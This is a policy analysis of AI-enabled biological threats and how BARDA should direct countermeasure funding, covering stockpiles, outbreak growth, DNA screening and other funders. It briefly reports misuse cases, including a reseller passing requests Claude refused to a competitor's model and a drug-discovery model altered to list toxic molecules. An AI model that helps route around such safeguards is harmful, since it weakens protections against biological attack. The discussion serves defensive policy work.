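Other studies are just as hard to reconcile. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, but all the tasks were on a computer. It also cites critics who think researchers exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill and who found that current models give accurate guidance on advanced virus work. The paper concludes that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that physical work is still a substantial barrier.

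In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models were dangerous, but could not rule it out. These precautions were mostly about misuse by novices. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic extended the concern to experts. Its tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

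Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists used its model, Claude, from countries where the company does not offer it. Two involved research on changes that could make a virus more dangerous. A third was a grant application about how poxviruses evade the immune system, and the other two concerned venoms and toxins. All this research could also serve medicine, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

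The amount of help varied. Anthropic's filters blocked a researcher working on bird flu from using its stronger models, and the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. In the poxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application in about an hour. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

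Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before their release, called them "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic does not take them as evidence that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent. That is a fair reading of what the company saw, but it can see only activity on its own service. One reseller sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

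A skilled team is harder for BARDA to defend against than a novice. A novice would probably try to copy a known agent, for which the stockpile may hold a drug. A team with virologists and a laboratory could alter the agent or choose a different one.

Kaelber (2026) argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI already helps moderately skilled people change existing viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones. Scientists have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, but Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which anyone has used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown that it works. These limits may not last. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general AI systems combined with specialised biological tools may have abilities that tests of either one alone would miss.

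### What would not have come anyway

*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) points out that drug companies spend their AI money mainly on common diseases, leaving little for rare, fast-changing or engineered pathogens. BARDA's money should therefore make the most difference on those pathogens, and much less difference on a general design tool that a drug company would have built within a year.

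COVID-19 offers the best evidence that public money can make a product available sooner. Vaccines were developed within a year only because of 15 years of earlier coronavirus research and $12 billion of federal investment, according to the Center for Health Security's *Disease X Medical Countermeasure Program*. BARDA also credits its quick response to a decade of its own investment in adaptable technology. Both organisations have an interest in more funding of this kind, but the years of research behind Moderna's two-day vaccine design support their case.

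### Listed agents and Disease X

A stockpile of specific products works better against natural outbreaks than against an informed attacker. Suppose ten agents could cause a serious outbreak and the stockpile covers six. If one of the ten emerges at random, the stockpile has a 60 per cent chance of covering it. An attacker who knows which six are covered, and could use any of the ten, will choose one of the other four. A broader product with a 50 per cent chance of working against each agent would do slightly worse against natural outbreaks but far better against this attacker.

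Countermeasures against the threats on BioShield's list are still worth having if the agents attackers could use instead are less deadly or harder to obtain, but they become less useful as AI helps attackers obtain those agents or make them deadlier.

The five-year estimate for all the HHS agencies already favours broader work, as these figures from ASPR show.

| Area | Estimated need, fiscal 2025–2029 |
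|---|---|
| Anthrax | $1.40 billion |
| Botulism | $0.36 billion |
| Smallpox | $2.26 billion |
| Ebola, Marburg and related viruses | $2.95 billion |
| Other viral families | $1.42 billion |
| Broad-spectrum antimicrobials | $4.46 billion |
| Pandemic influenza | $15.65 billion |
| Threat-agnostic and multi-threat work | $22.46 billion |

The last line is more than three times the first four combined. Only part of it would go to unknown viruses, because it also covers work such as detecting chemicals and radiation. Like the rest of the estimate, it depends heavily on money for 2027 to 2029 that Congress has not provided.

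Congress required BARDA to set up its main programme for unknown pathogens, which is named after Disease X, a placeholder for a disease that nobody has yet identified. The programme supports threat-agnostic products and US factories that can switch to making a new product.

The Center for Health Security recommends organising countermeasure development by viral family. Scientists choose a representative virus and develop a vaccine or drug against it, learning which parts of the virus make good targets and how to test a product. When a dangerous virus from the same family appears, they change the target and keep as much of the rest as they can. NIH supports a network that applies this approach to nine families.

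BARDA has to decide which viruses to prepare for first. *A Framework for Assessing Viral Pathogens* describes a tool that helps it compare them using public data. Staff can update the data after a new outbreak. Ranking viruses this way makes sense for natural threats, but an attacker might choose a virus because it ranked low and nobody had prepared for it.

Family-based work would also do little against a toxin or a virus from an unstudied family. Kaelber's argument is more reassuring, because if attackers can only alter existing viruses, preparing for natural pandemics also provides much of the preparation needed for attacks.

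Funding is the larger problem. At $10 million a year, the minimum senators once set for Disease X, BARDA would need about a century to pay for one product that costs close to $1 billion.

### Engineered resistance

An attacker could also use a listed agent and try to make it resistant to the drugs in the stockpile. ASPR's plans partly allow for this. BARDA hopes to develop another smallpox drug in case the virus becomes resistant to the current ones, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) checks published virus sequences for mutations that could make stockpiled products less effective.

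Suppose an attacker has a 40 per cent chance of making a strain that resists one drug and is still dangerous. If the stockpile holds two drugs that work in unrelated ways, the chance of defeating both might be 16 per cent, but if both drugs attack the same part of the virus, that chance could stay close to 40 per cent. The second drug is therefore worth much more if it works differently from the first, even if it is slightly less effective.

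Broad-spectrum drugs need the same kind of backup. An antiviral that works against 20 viruses is very useful, but if it were the only treatment for all of them, an attacker would have to overcome only one drug.

NIH is supporting an antiviral that blocks a human protein several kinds of virus need to multiply. Viruses cannot mutate this protein, so they should be less able to develop resistance to the drug. The drug has worked in mice, but human trials have not begun, and blocking the body's own proteins can cause side effects.

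BARDA also wants treatments for the damage an infection causes, such as lung failure. These treatments would not depend on the pathogen and could save patients when every antiviral had failed, but they would not stop the disease from spreading.

New antibiotics are one of the safer investments. Doctors need them for naturally resistant infections even if no attack occurs, and ASPR expects the same kinds of drugs to help against both natural and engineered resistance.

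### Whether the research also helps attackers

Software that designs medicines can also design harmful molecules. Chan and colleagues recount how researchers made a small change to a drug-discovery model so that it favored toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, it had listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons. Someone would still have to make and test the molecules before they could be used as weapons.

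Many such tools are already public. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that 23 per cent of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

BARDA gives attackers little if it pays a company to use a tool that anyone can download. It could give them more by paying for new data on, for example, which mutations let a virus escape a drug. Developers need these data to make better drugs, but attackers could use them too. BARDA's refusal to fund gain-of-function research does not settle who should have access to such data or to a model trained on them.

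Feldman and Feldman would give access only to certified laboratories and trusted partners. This would slow some honest researchers, but that seems reasonable for the most sensitive data. A company could also publish its finished antiviral and keep the model private, since the drug reveals much less than the model that found it.

Kaelber expects AI biology tools to produce cures before they cause harm. He says the best methods in 2022 produced about one working protein in a thousand designs, while by 2025 about half could work, so a small team can now make real progress. Half is probably too high as an average, since Chai Discovery's rate in 2025 was 16 per cent. The improvement also helps attackers. Defenders, unlike attackers, must prove that a product is safe and then make millions of doses. But attackers cannot easily find out whether an altered virus will spread among people.

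### What thirty days are worth

If nothing slows an outbreak, its size multiplies over time by:

2^(days ÷ doubling time)

When cases double every five days, they double six times in 30 days, so a countermeasure that arrives 30 days earlier reaches an outbreak 64 times smaller. If cases double every ten days, the outbreak is only eight times smaller.

The table shows the total number of people infected in a hypothetical US outbreak that begins with 100 infections.

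| Day | Doubling every five days | Doubling every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6,400 | 800 |
| 60 | 409,600 | 6,400 |
| 90 | 26 million | 51,200 |
| 100 | 105 million | 102,400 |
| 120 | 1.7 billion (impossible) | 409,600 |

The formula stops working when the virus begins to run out of people to infect. In the faster outbreak, the formula gives 105 million infections by day 100, almost a third of the US population. Growth would already be slowing by then because more people would be immune or staying at home. Having a vaccine on day 90 instead of day 120 would still help, but it would shrink the outbreak by far less than a factor of 64.

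A smaller outbreak also does not guarantee a proportionally smaller death toll. If the first doses protect only a few people, the disease will keep spreading until more doses arrive. The calculation does not apply to agents like anthrax, which do not spread from person to person.

Slowing an outbreak can prevent more infections than speeding up a vaccine. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every five days, about 1.6 million people will have caught the disease by the time a vaccine arrives on day 70. If cases double every ten days, the total is 102,400 even if the vaccine takes until day 100.

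Earlier detection helps in the same way as faster development. In the faster outbreak, if work on a vaccine starts ten days sooner, the outbreak is a quarter as large when the vaccine is ready.

### Masks, cleaner air, detection and screening

Some defences work even when no one knows which pathogen is spreading. A good mask filters particles whether they carry influenza or an unknown virus.

| Defence | What people must know about the pathogen | When it helps | Main weakness |
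|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | That it spreads through the air | Within days, if people have them | People must wear them |
| Cleaner indoor air | Nothing, once the equipment is running | Continuously | Equipping buildings takes years |
| Sequencing of all the genetic material in a sample | Very little | Early in an outbreak | It gives a warning but no protection |
| Screening of DNA orders | Usually the sequences of known threats | Before an attack | It can miss altered sequences |
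| Stockpiled drug | The agent or its family | Within hours or days | Attackers can choose something else |
| New vaccine | Its genetic sequence | After months | Trials, production and public trust |

Vaccines, masks and cleaner air work well together. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others on average. If masks and cleaner air prevent 40 per cent of infections, the number falls to 1.5 and the outbreak still grows. A vaccine that prevents 40 per cent would have the same effect on its own. With both, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. A mediocre vaccine may be enough if people also wear masks and breathe cleaner air.

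Screening DNA orders, by contrast, could prevent an attack altogether. DNA manufacturers can check each order for dangerous sequences before shipping it. Chan and colleagues call this a critical control point because it comes just before a digital design becomes a physical molecule. But many screening systems flag sequences that are similar to known threats, and AI can help design one that has the same function as a known threat but looks quite different.

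Feldman and Feldman tested software that might help with screening by predicting whether a viral protein can attach to human cells. They gave three leading programs 13 pairs of proteins already known to bind. The programs missed four to six of the pairs, and all three failed on four altered versions of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein. The test was small, and because it included no harmless proteins, it does not show how often the programs would raise false alarms. The results suggest that this software is not ready to replace ordinary screening.

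BARDA can do little about most of these defences because it develops medical products. CDC handles much of the government's work on masks and wastewater monitoring. The main overlap is detection, where BARDA funds sequencing tests that could identify an unknown pathogen in a patient. Air filters and DNA screening would need money or rules from elsewhere, even if they reduced risk more cheaply than another vaccine.

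### Deterrence and prevention

Good defences may also discourage attacks, as Meekins argued about mRNA vaccines. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI and cheaper biotechnology are giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, which makes traditional deterrence harder. It proposes making the United States resilient enough that an attack would achieve less, while also improving prevention, detection and the ability to identify the attacker. Rep. Trahan's office likewise describes countermeasures as a deterrent to biological weapons in its summary of a Disease X bill.

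Suppose a hostile government values the disruption from an attack at 100 and puts the downsides for itself, including retaliation, at 60. If countermeasures would halve the disruption, the attack is no longer worthwhile. This reasoning is much weaker for a terrorist group that would be satisfied with a small outbreak, or for a person who does not care about retaliation.

Deterrence also works only if the enemy knows about the defence. Publishing the contents of a stockpile shows attackers what it lacks, but a government can advertise an adaptable vaccine technology without revealing a gap. BARDA plans yearly production runs to test its rapid-response technologies, and a publicised success would probably impress an enemy more than the size of the budget.

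Secrecy can make a defensive programme look threatening. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive. Other governments know this history, so they may suspect a secretive American programme of hiding weapons work too.

A common worry is that confidence in countermeasures will weaken support for prevention. Feldman and Feldman give some grounds for this worry when they call resilience "the only viable defense" against pathogens that might spread faster than health systems can detect them. A filter that stops some dangerous designs still leaves fewer attacks to respond to, even though they are right that no filter can stop every one.

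Prevention and response together reduce expected harm more than either does alone. If countermeasures halve the harm from an attack and prevention halves the chance of one, expected harm falls by three-quarters. If officials instead relax prevention because they trust the countermeasures, and the chance of an attack doubles, expected harm is no lower than before.

There is little sign that generous spending on countermeasures has caused this kind of complacency. In October, Panjabi (2026) wrote in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that a bipartisan Senate bill on DNA screening had not moved since January, but BARDA's own funding had barely grown either. Panjabi also described a new voluntary agreement between the White House and AI companies that largely lets the companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

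Kaelber doubts that stronger safeguards on chatbots would do much to prevent biological attacks, because the most important design tools are other kinds of AI. Anthropic's cases partly support this. Its filters blocked the most dangerous virus work but did little to hinder the toxin research, because the company had designed them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic now thinks only verified users should have access to its most advanced biological capabilities.

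Panjabi would concentrate on the physical steps that AI has not removed, such as obtaining DNA and using a laboratory. That would also protect people whom no countermeasure can reach in time. In the faster outbreak described earlier, even a vaccine ready on day 60, ahead of the government's 100-day goal, would come too late for 409,600 people.

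## Other funders and proposals for directing BARDA's money

Several other organisations pay for AI-enabled countermeasures, but most fund discovery or give researchers access to AI models. BARDA would gain little by duplicating that work and could do more by developing and buying the resulting products.

### Who pays for early research

In 2022 NIH awarded $577 million to create nine centres that would look for antivirals against viruses with pandemic potential. The centres were to take their best candidates as far as late preclinical development, the last stage before human trials. One centre, the ASAP consortium, received $68 million (Shania Kennedy, *NIH Awards $68M to AI Company as Part of Antiviral Drug Development*). Its members include PostEra, a company whose AI proposes molecules, plans quick ways to make them and chooses which experiments to run first.

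BARDA may already be supporting some of this work. Four of the nine SMART Antiviral Prize winners that ASPR named in August took part in NIH's centres: Emory, Stanford, Hackensack Meridian and Memorial Sloan Kettering. The overlap is only suggestive, because a large university could have entered an unrelated project.

NIH also funded AI-designed vaccines. A University of Washington centre was due to receive $13.6 million a year for three years (about $41 million), according to UW Medicine's *AI enlisted to design vaccines against pandemic threats*. Its scientists chose Lassa, Rift Valley fever and Hendra viruses as targets, hoping that a design effective against one virus will also work against its relatives. The centre's leader, Neil King, had already helped create SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that UW Medicine calls the first computationally designed protein medicine.

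Both NIH figures date from when the awards were announced. NIAID has since given pandemic preparedness a lower priority, so the centres may have received less.

ARPA-H, an HHS agency for high-risk health research, runs the APECx programme, which uses AI to design proteins for broadly protective vaccines. The programme has five teams, and the amount each receives depends on whether it meets milestones. One team works on flaviviruses and another on alphaviruses, the group that includes chikungunya. BARDA's prize seeks drugs against the same viruses, so the two agencies' projects complement each other. Two other teams work on herpesviruses, which already infect many people, so a private company might be willing to develop a successful vaccine.

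The defence department has paid for data that could help AI design antibodies. In 2024 it gave A-Alpha Bio $14.5 million to expand a project with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to GeekWire. The company makes yeast cells that carry different proteins and fuse when those proteins bind. It had used these cells to measure nearly 10 million pairings of antibodies and targets from three families of pathogens. Models trained on these data should need fewer new experiments when an unfamiliar pathogen from one of those families appears.

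The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is more like BARDA because it supports vaccines through clinical trials. It wants developers to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days after a new threat is identified. But CEPI has no national stockpile to fill, so it cannot offer a company the kind of sale that BARDA can.

| Funder and project | Announced support | Main stage |
|---|---|---|
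| NIH: ASAP consortium | $68 million | Antiviral discovery and preclinical work |
| NIH: University of Washington centre | About $41 million over three years | Vaccine and antibody design, with animal tests |
| ARPA-H: APECx | Varies by team and milestone | Vaccine design |
| Defence department: A-Alpha Bio | $14.5 million, after $3.4 million in 2022 and 2023 | Antibody data and models |
| UK: AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in company support | Detection and countermeasure research |
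| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Free use of an AI model | Research by outside developers |
| Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | Access to models and a drug-design team | Detection, and vaccine and drug design |

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a non-profit laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million (about $134 million). BARDA's RAPID programme, by comparison, has $15 million to $20 million.

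OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also take part.

Most of the £300 million headline figure is therefore not cash, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. Computing credits help only projects that need more computing. A team that needs £10 million for experiments and £1 million for computing would save at most £1 million from £5 million in credits.

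The government did not name a director or site at the launch, or say how many years the £100 million is meant to cover. Spread over two years, it would be £50 million a year, which is a large budget for a new laboratory. Over ten years, it would be £10 million a year.

The lab's link to the medicines regulator may be as important as its computing power. The lab and the regulator will prepare for health emergencies together, and the lab's work will inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines. If the regulator decides before an outbreak what evidence it will need, developers could avoid some of the delays that faster design cannot remove.

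The lab will cover only part of the path to a product. The wider package includes a separate £65 million for developing countermeasures, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室* (2026). That sum would still not pay for many late-stage trials.

### What AI companies offer

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026. A month later it announced that it would offer the model free to approved developers of biological defences and give access to selected US government and allied teams. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Lawrence Livermore, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CEPI among the company's partners. Livermore combines AI with simulations and laboratory tests to design and evaluate countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins laboratory intends to use the model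 to screen altered enzymes, partly for new treatments.

In its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI asks governments to pay for places to test AI-supported research, strengthen manufacturing and modernise how they buy products. These requests are reasonable, since AI does not remove the need for laboratories and factories. Meeting them would also make OpenAI's models more valuable, because a government that tests and buys more AI-designed products will probably need more AI.

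Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, announced their own programme in July. Isomorphic has set up a team to help governments and non-profits design countermeasures during an outbreak, according to Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026). DeepMind will also give trusted researchers access to its latest systems for vaccine design. A government would still have to settle who owns a drug that Isomorphic's team designs, and who pays for its trials.

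The two companies had more than 15 partnerships by July. This suggests that governments and researchers are interested, but it doesn't show how much sooner a countermeasure will arrive. Google and OpenAI also have a commercial reason to emphasise defence. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) notes that the models that could help prevent biological threats could also create new risks. Evidence of the models' benefits could help the companies argue against strict limits on biological uses.

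### Where BARDA's next dollar would add most

Unlike most of these funders, BARDA can both pay for late development and promise to buy the finished product. The defence department can buy medicines for troops, and the British government for its population, but NIH's research centres and the AI companies' programmes cannot provide a drugmaker with a buyer.

Suppose other funders have found ten promising drugs, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, and BARDA can afford to develop three. The chance that at least one succeeds is 66 per cent. With enough extra money to develop a fourth, the chance would rise to 76 per cent. If BARDA spent that money on discovery instead and still developed only three drugs, each would need about a 38 per cent chance of success to give the same 76 per cent chance.

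AI might achieve such an improvement. In the earlier example, better phase 1 results raised the chance of success from 30 to 44 per cent. But drug companies and AI companies are already paying to improve the general methods, so BARDA does not need to fund all of that progress.

Extra money may be most useful for phase 1 trials, the first tests in humans. NIH's antiviral centres and the SMART prize both stop before this stage, while BARDA's open call requires phase 1 data for a new influenza antiviral. BARDA could fund phase 1 trials of the best broad-spectrum drugs that lack a commercial market. It could also state in advance which results would lead to further development and a purchase, since a drug without a likely buyer could stall after phase 1.

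Drug discovery would deserve more of BARDA's money if NIH withdrew from it. Before BARDA starts its planned search for filovirus drugs, for example, it should find out which compounds NIH's centres have already tried, since filoviruses were among the families those centres could study. If that research has stopped, BARDA might make more progress by developing one of the centres' good compounds than by paying a company to start again.

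The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *The USG needs to support MCM development for future health emergencies* (2025) argues that developing countermeasures early can avoid a much larger emergency appropriation later. The savings depend on choosing products that turn out to be needed, so the case is strongest for drugs and vaccines that developers can adapt to several related viruses.

### Paying for readiness before an outbreak

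In the Belfer Center report on deterrence by resilience, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines in that program commit aircraft that the US military can use in an emergency. Companies in the new reserve would commit drug-design teams, computing power, development staff and factories.

BARDA could start a small reserve under current law. Its statute lets it pay for emergency manufacturing capacity and support research software, and other transaction agreements allow flexible terms. A reserve covering several departments would need new money from Congress and probably clearer rules about who could activate it.

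Suppose a company spends $40 million a year to keep a design team and production line ready, and the government expects to need them once every 20 years. If the government paid only in an emergency, the company would need about $800 million each time to cover its costs, before interest. An annual fee of $40 million would cost the government the same on average and spare the company a long wait for a payment that might never come.

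The main objection is that the government could pay for years and then find that the capacity does not work. Contamination at Emergent's Baltimore plant, which was part of an earlier HHS readiness programme, shows that the risk is serious. BARDA could make part of the fee depend on a yearly exercise in which the company must make a usable product against a pathogen it did not choose. The exercise would cost more than an inspection, but it would test staff and suppliers as well as equipment.

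Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want major hospitals to keep clinical trial teams ready under contracts agreed in advance. This would address a delay that AI cannot remove. BARDA could already contract with willing hospitals, but Congress would have to require others to join.

Hospitals might reasonably object to a new duty without steady funding. R&D World reports that the President's 2027 budget would abolish the Hospital Preparedness Program, although it would spare countermeasure development and the stockpile. Congress would need to pay for the trial teams to keep them in place between emergencies.

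### Freeing BioShield from the threat list

Jacob Swett and Aman Patel of the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity want Congress to let BioShield buy products for threats that lack a material threat determination. In rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, they argue that Homeland Security has been too slow to make these determinations. They compare PHEMCE with DARPA, the defence research agency, which first worked almost entirely on space and later supported computing and mRNA technology.

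The comparison is imperfect because DARPA mostly funds research, while the limit the proposal would lift applies to BioShield, which buys products. A research agency can explore many uncertain ideas with small awards, but a purchase fund that did the same could run short of money for anthrax or smallpox treatments whose makers have no other large customer.

The list also limits lobbying, because a company has to connect its product to a threat that security officials have recognised. Congress could keep some of that protection by allowing only part of the fund to go to unlisted threats. A 20 per cent share of BioShield's 2026 funding would be $170 million, more than twice the $75 million a year that ASPR plans to spend on rapid response capabilities. In the meantime, BARDA can support products that work against both listed and unlisted pathogens.

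Swett and Patel also ask ASPR to survey technologies other than medicines, such as air filtration, better respirators and ultraviolet light that disinfects occupied rooms. ASPR could do this without a new law, but BARDA might not be able to fund the recommended technologies because its powers mainly cover medical products. Blueprint Biosecurity exists to advance these technologies, so ASPR should compare their costs and benefits independently.

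### Requests for the new preparedness law

Representatives Dunn and Trahan asked for outside comments before they introduced their preparedness bill in November. The Global Health Technologies Coalition (2026), which campaigns for global health research, responded in February that Congress should protect BARDA's work on emerging diseases and extend some of the agency's powers.

| Request | What BARDA could do now | What needs Congress | Main objection |
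|---|---|---|---|
| $775 million a year for influenza and emerging diseases | Fund work tied to influenza, a listed threat or an adaptable technology | Dedicated funding | Without new money, it would take over a third of BARDA's budget |
| Explicit support for mRNA technology | Fund it if the HHS secretary agrees | A requirement to fund it | Permission alone would not bind an unwilling secretary |
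| Public reports on each product | Publish more details voluntarily | A lasting duty to report | Some details could reveal gaps to attackers |
| An end to the venture partnership's 2028 expiry date | Continue investing until then | An extension | Venture investors favour products with commercial markets |
| Loans for large factories | Study whether loans would work | Authority to lend | A factory without steady customers may be unable to repay |

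The coalition says BARDA and outside experts have endorsed the $775 million figure. It is far above the $10 million minimum senators once set for Disease X. Congress could authorise the larger amount in the preparedness law and still leave it out of the yearly appropriation, so companies could not rely on the authorisation alone.

The mRNA request would also do less than it appears to, because BARDA had enough authority to fund mRNA vaccines before 2025 and the secretary ended the work anyway. A required minimum level of funding for adaptable vaccine technologies would protect them better, though it could force BARDA to keep paying for a method that had stopped producing good results.

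Better public reporting may be the easiest improvement. The coalition wants BARDA to publish the funding amount, threat, product type and development stage for each project. Outsiders could then compare how many products from each funding instrument reached approval. BARDA could withhold details of the most sensitive projects and still publish the rest.

The American Society for Microbiology, in *ASM Responds to RFI on PAHPA Reauthorization*, asked Congress to include the PASTEUR Act in the reauthorization. Under the act, the government would pay for access to important antibiotics through a subscription instead of by the dose. A subscription suits drugs that doctors should use sparingly, because the maker earns money even when sales are low. It is hard to set a fee that rewards a useful new drug without overpaying for one that adds little.

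### What industry wants

The Alliance for Biosecurity, whose members include drug companies, asked for much more money in its 2026 budget request.

| Programme | Funding in 2025 | Alliance's request for 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced development | $1.015 billion | $1.400 billion | $385 million |
| BioShield | $825 million | $1.000 billion | $175 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $335 million | $410 million | $75 million |
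| Strategic National Stockpile | $980 million | $1.588 billion | $608 million |

It requested a separate $300 million for emerging diseases. The largest increase would go to the stockpile, which mostly buys existing products. The increase would help cover the cost of the BioShield products now moving there and would benefit companies that already have something to sell. A start-up with a new antiviral would gain more from the money for advanced development.

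Congress would have to provide these increases. The usual objection is that an industry group has no reason to identify spending the government could cut. Its request is better evidence of what suppliers want than of what the country needs, although PHEMCE's estimate of need was higher for most of these programmes.

The Alliance also wants PHEMCE to set up an advisory committee that includes private companies, and to make decisions about stockpile needs "in concert with the advisory committee". Companies know how long production takes and when a factory might close, so PHEMCE should hear from them. But suppliers should not help decide how much of their own products the government buys. PHEMCE could take their evidence in public and leave the decision to officials with no financial stake.

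### Giving developers computing power

BARDA could give developers some of what the UK lab offers without waiting for a new institution, either by reimbursing computing as a research cost or by having the VANGUARD hub provide model credits to small companies. Developers can also apply directly to OpenAI, whose *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lists countermeasure development as a supported use.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a much larger National Institute for Bioresilience, with its own computers and biological data. It would develop AI for biology, study threats and speed up work on countermeasures. Congress would need to create and fund it. It might duplicate what national laboratories and companies already have, unless it focused on data and tests they had little reason to pay for.

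Some of the people advising on this proposal work close to the field it would fund. Shankar Sundaram, who directs Lawrence Livermore's Bioresilience Incubator, wrote the Sherwood-Randall report's section on a national data facility. His laboratory works with OpenAI. His experience makes him worth consulting, but Congress should also get advice from people whose organisations would not compete for the money.

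Access also depends on the AI company. According to R&D World, OpenAI is setting its own terms for early government access in biology because the US government shelved a plan to standardise them. After a developer has built its research around a model, the company could change the terms, raise the price or withdraw the model. BARDA could reduce this risk by requiring developers to keep their data in a form that other models can use, and by paying for access to more than one model.

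Wider access could also make a model easier to misuse. OpenAI's programme restricts who may use GPT-Rosalind and excludes dangerous gain-of-function research. BARDA could add its own checks when it pays for access, but a strict approval process might shut out the small teams that most need that access.

### How outside groups influence BARDA

Companies can influence BARDA's plans long before it awards any money by answering its requests for information. Their answers can change which technologies a later competition accepts and what evidence it requires. The RAPID call came five months after BARDA first asked about faster antibodies. Companies have an interest in recommending requirements they can meet, so BARDA also needs answers from independent scientists and potential users.

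Companies can also join a consortium to compete for work that is closed to non-members. Besides BARDA's RRPV, ASPR uses the BioMaP-Consortium for drug manufacturing. In its *Request for Project Proposals*, the BioMaP-Consortium seeks ways to make drugs in smaller, more flexible facilities.

Advisory bodies offer less direct influence. The National Biodefense Science Board, for example, only makes recommendations, which the secretary can ignore. An earlier Senate bill, described in the Senate HELP Committee's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*, would have required HHS to share more about PHEMCE's recommendations and strengthened its consultation with public health officials.

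Outside groups also write language for Congress. The Alliance's 2026 request includes full paragraphs for appropriators to put in their committee report, including one urging BARDA and the stockpile to consult companies more often. The Senate committee had used the same wording two years earlier, though that does not show who wrote it first. Lobbyists can save congressional staff a lot of work by supplying finished text.

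A group that wants BARDA to prepare for unknown viruses would usually do better to win a specific sum than a sentence of support. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's 2027 statement, any item with a dollar figure in the law or its accompanying reports counts as a separate programme for certain budget rules. Agencies must also send the committees a spending plan within 45 days of enactment and explain proposed transfers.

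Large companies and trade groups can afford staff to follow all these processes, but a five-person start-up or a county health department usually cannot. BARDA could make the process fairer by accepting short responses, publishing summaries of what it received, and explaining which suggestions changed its plans.
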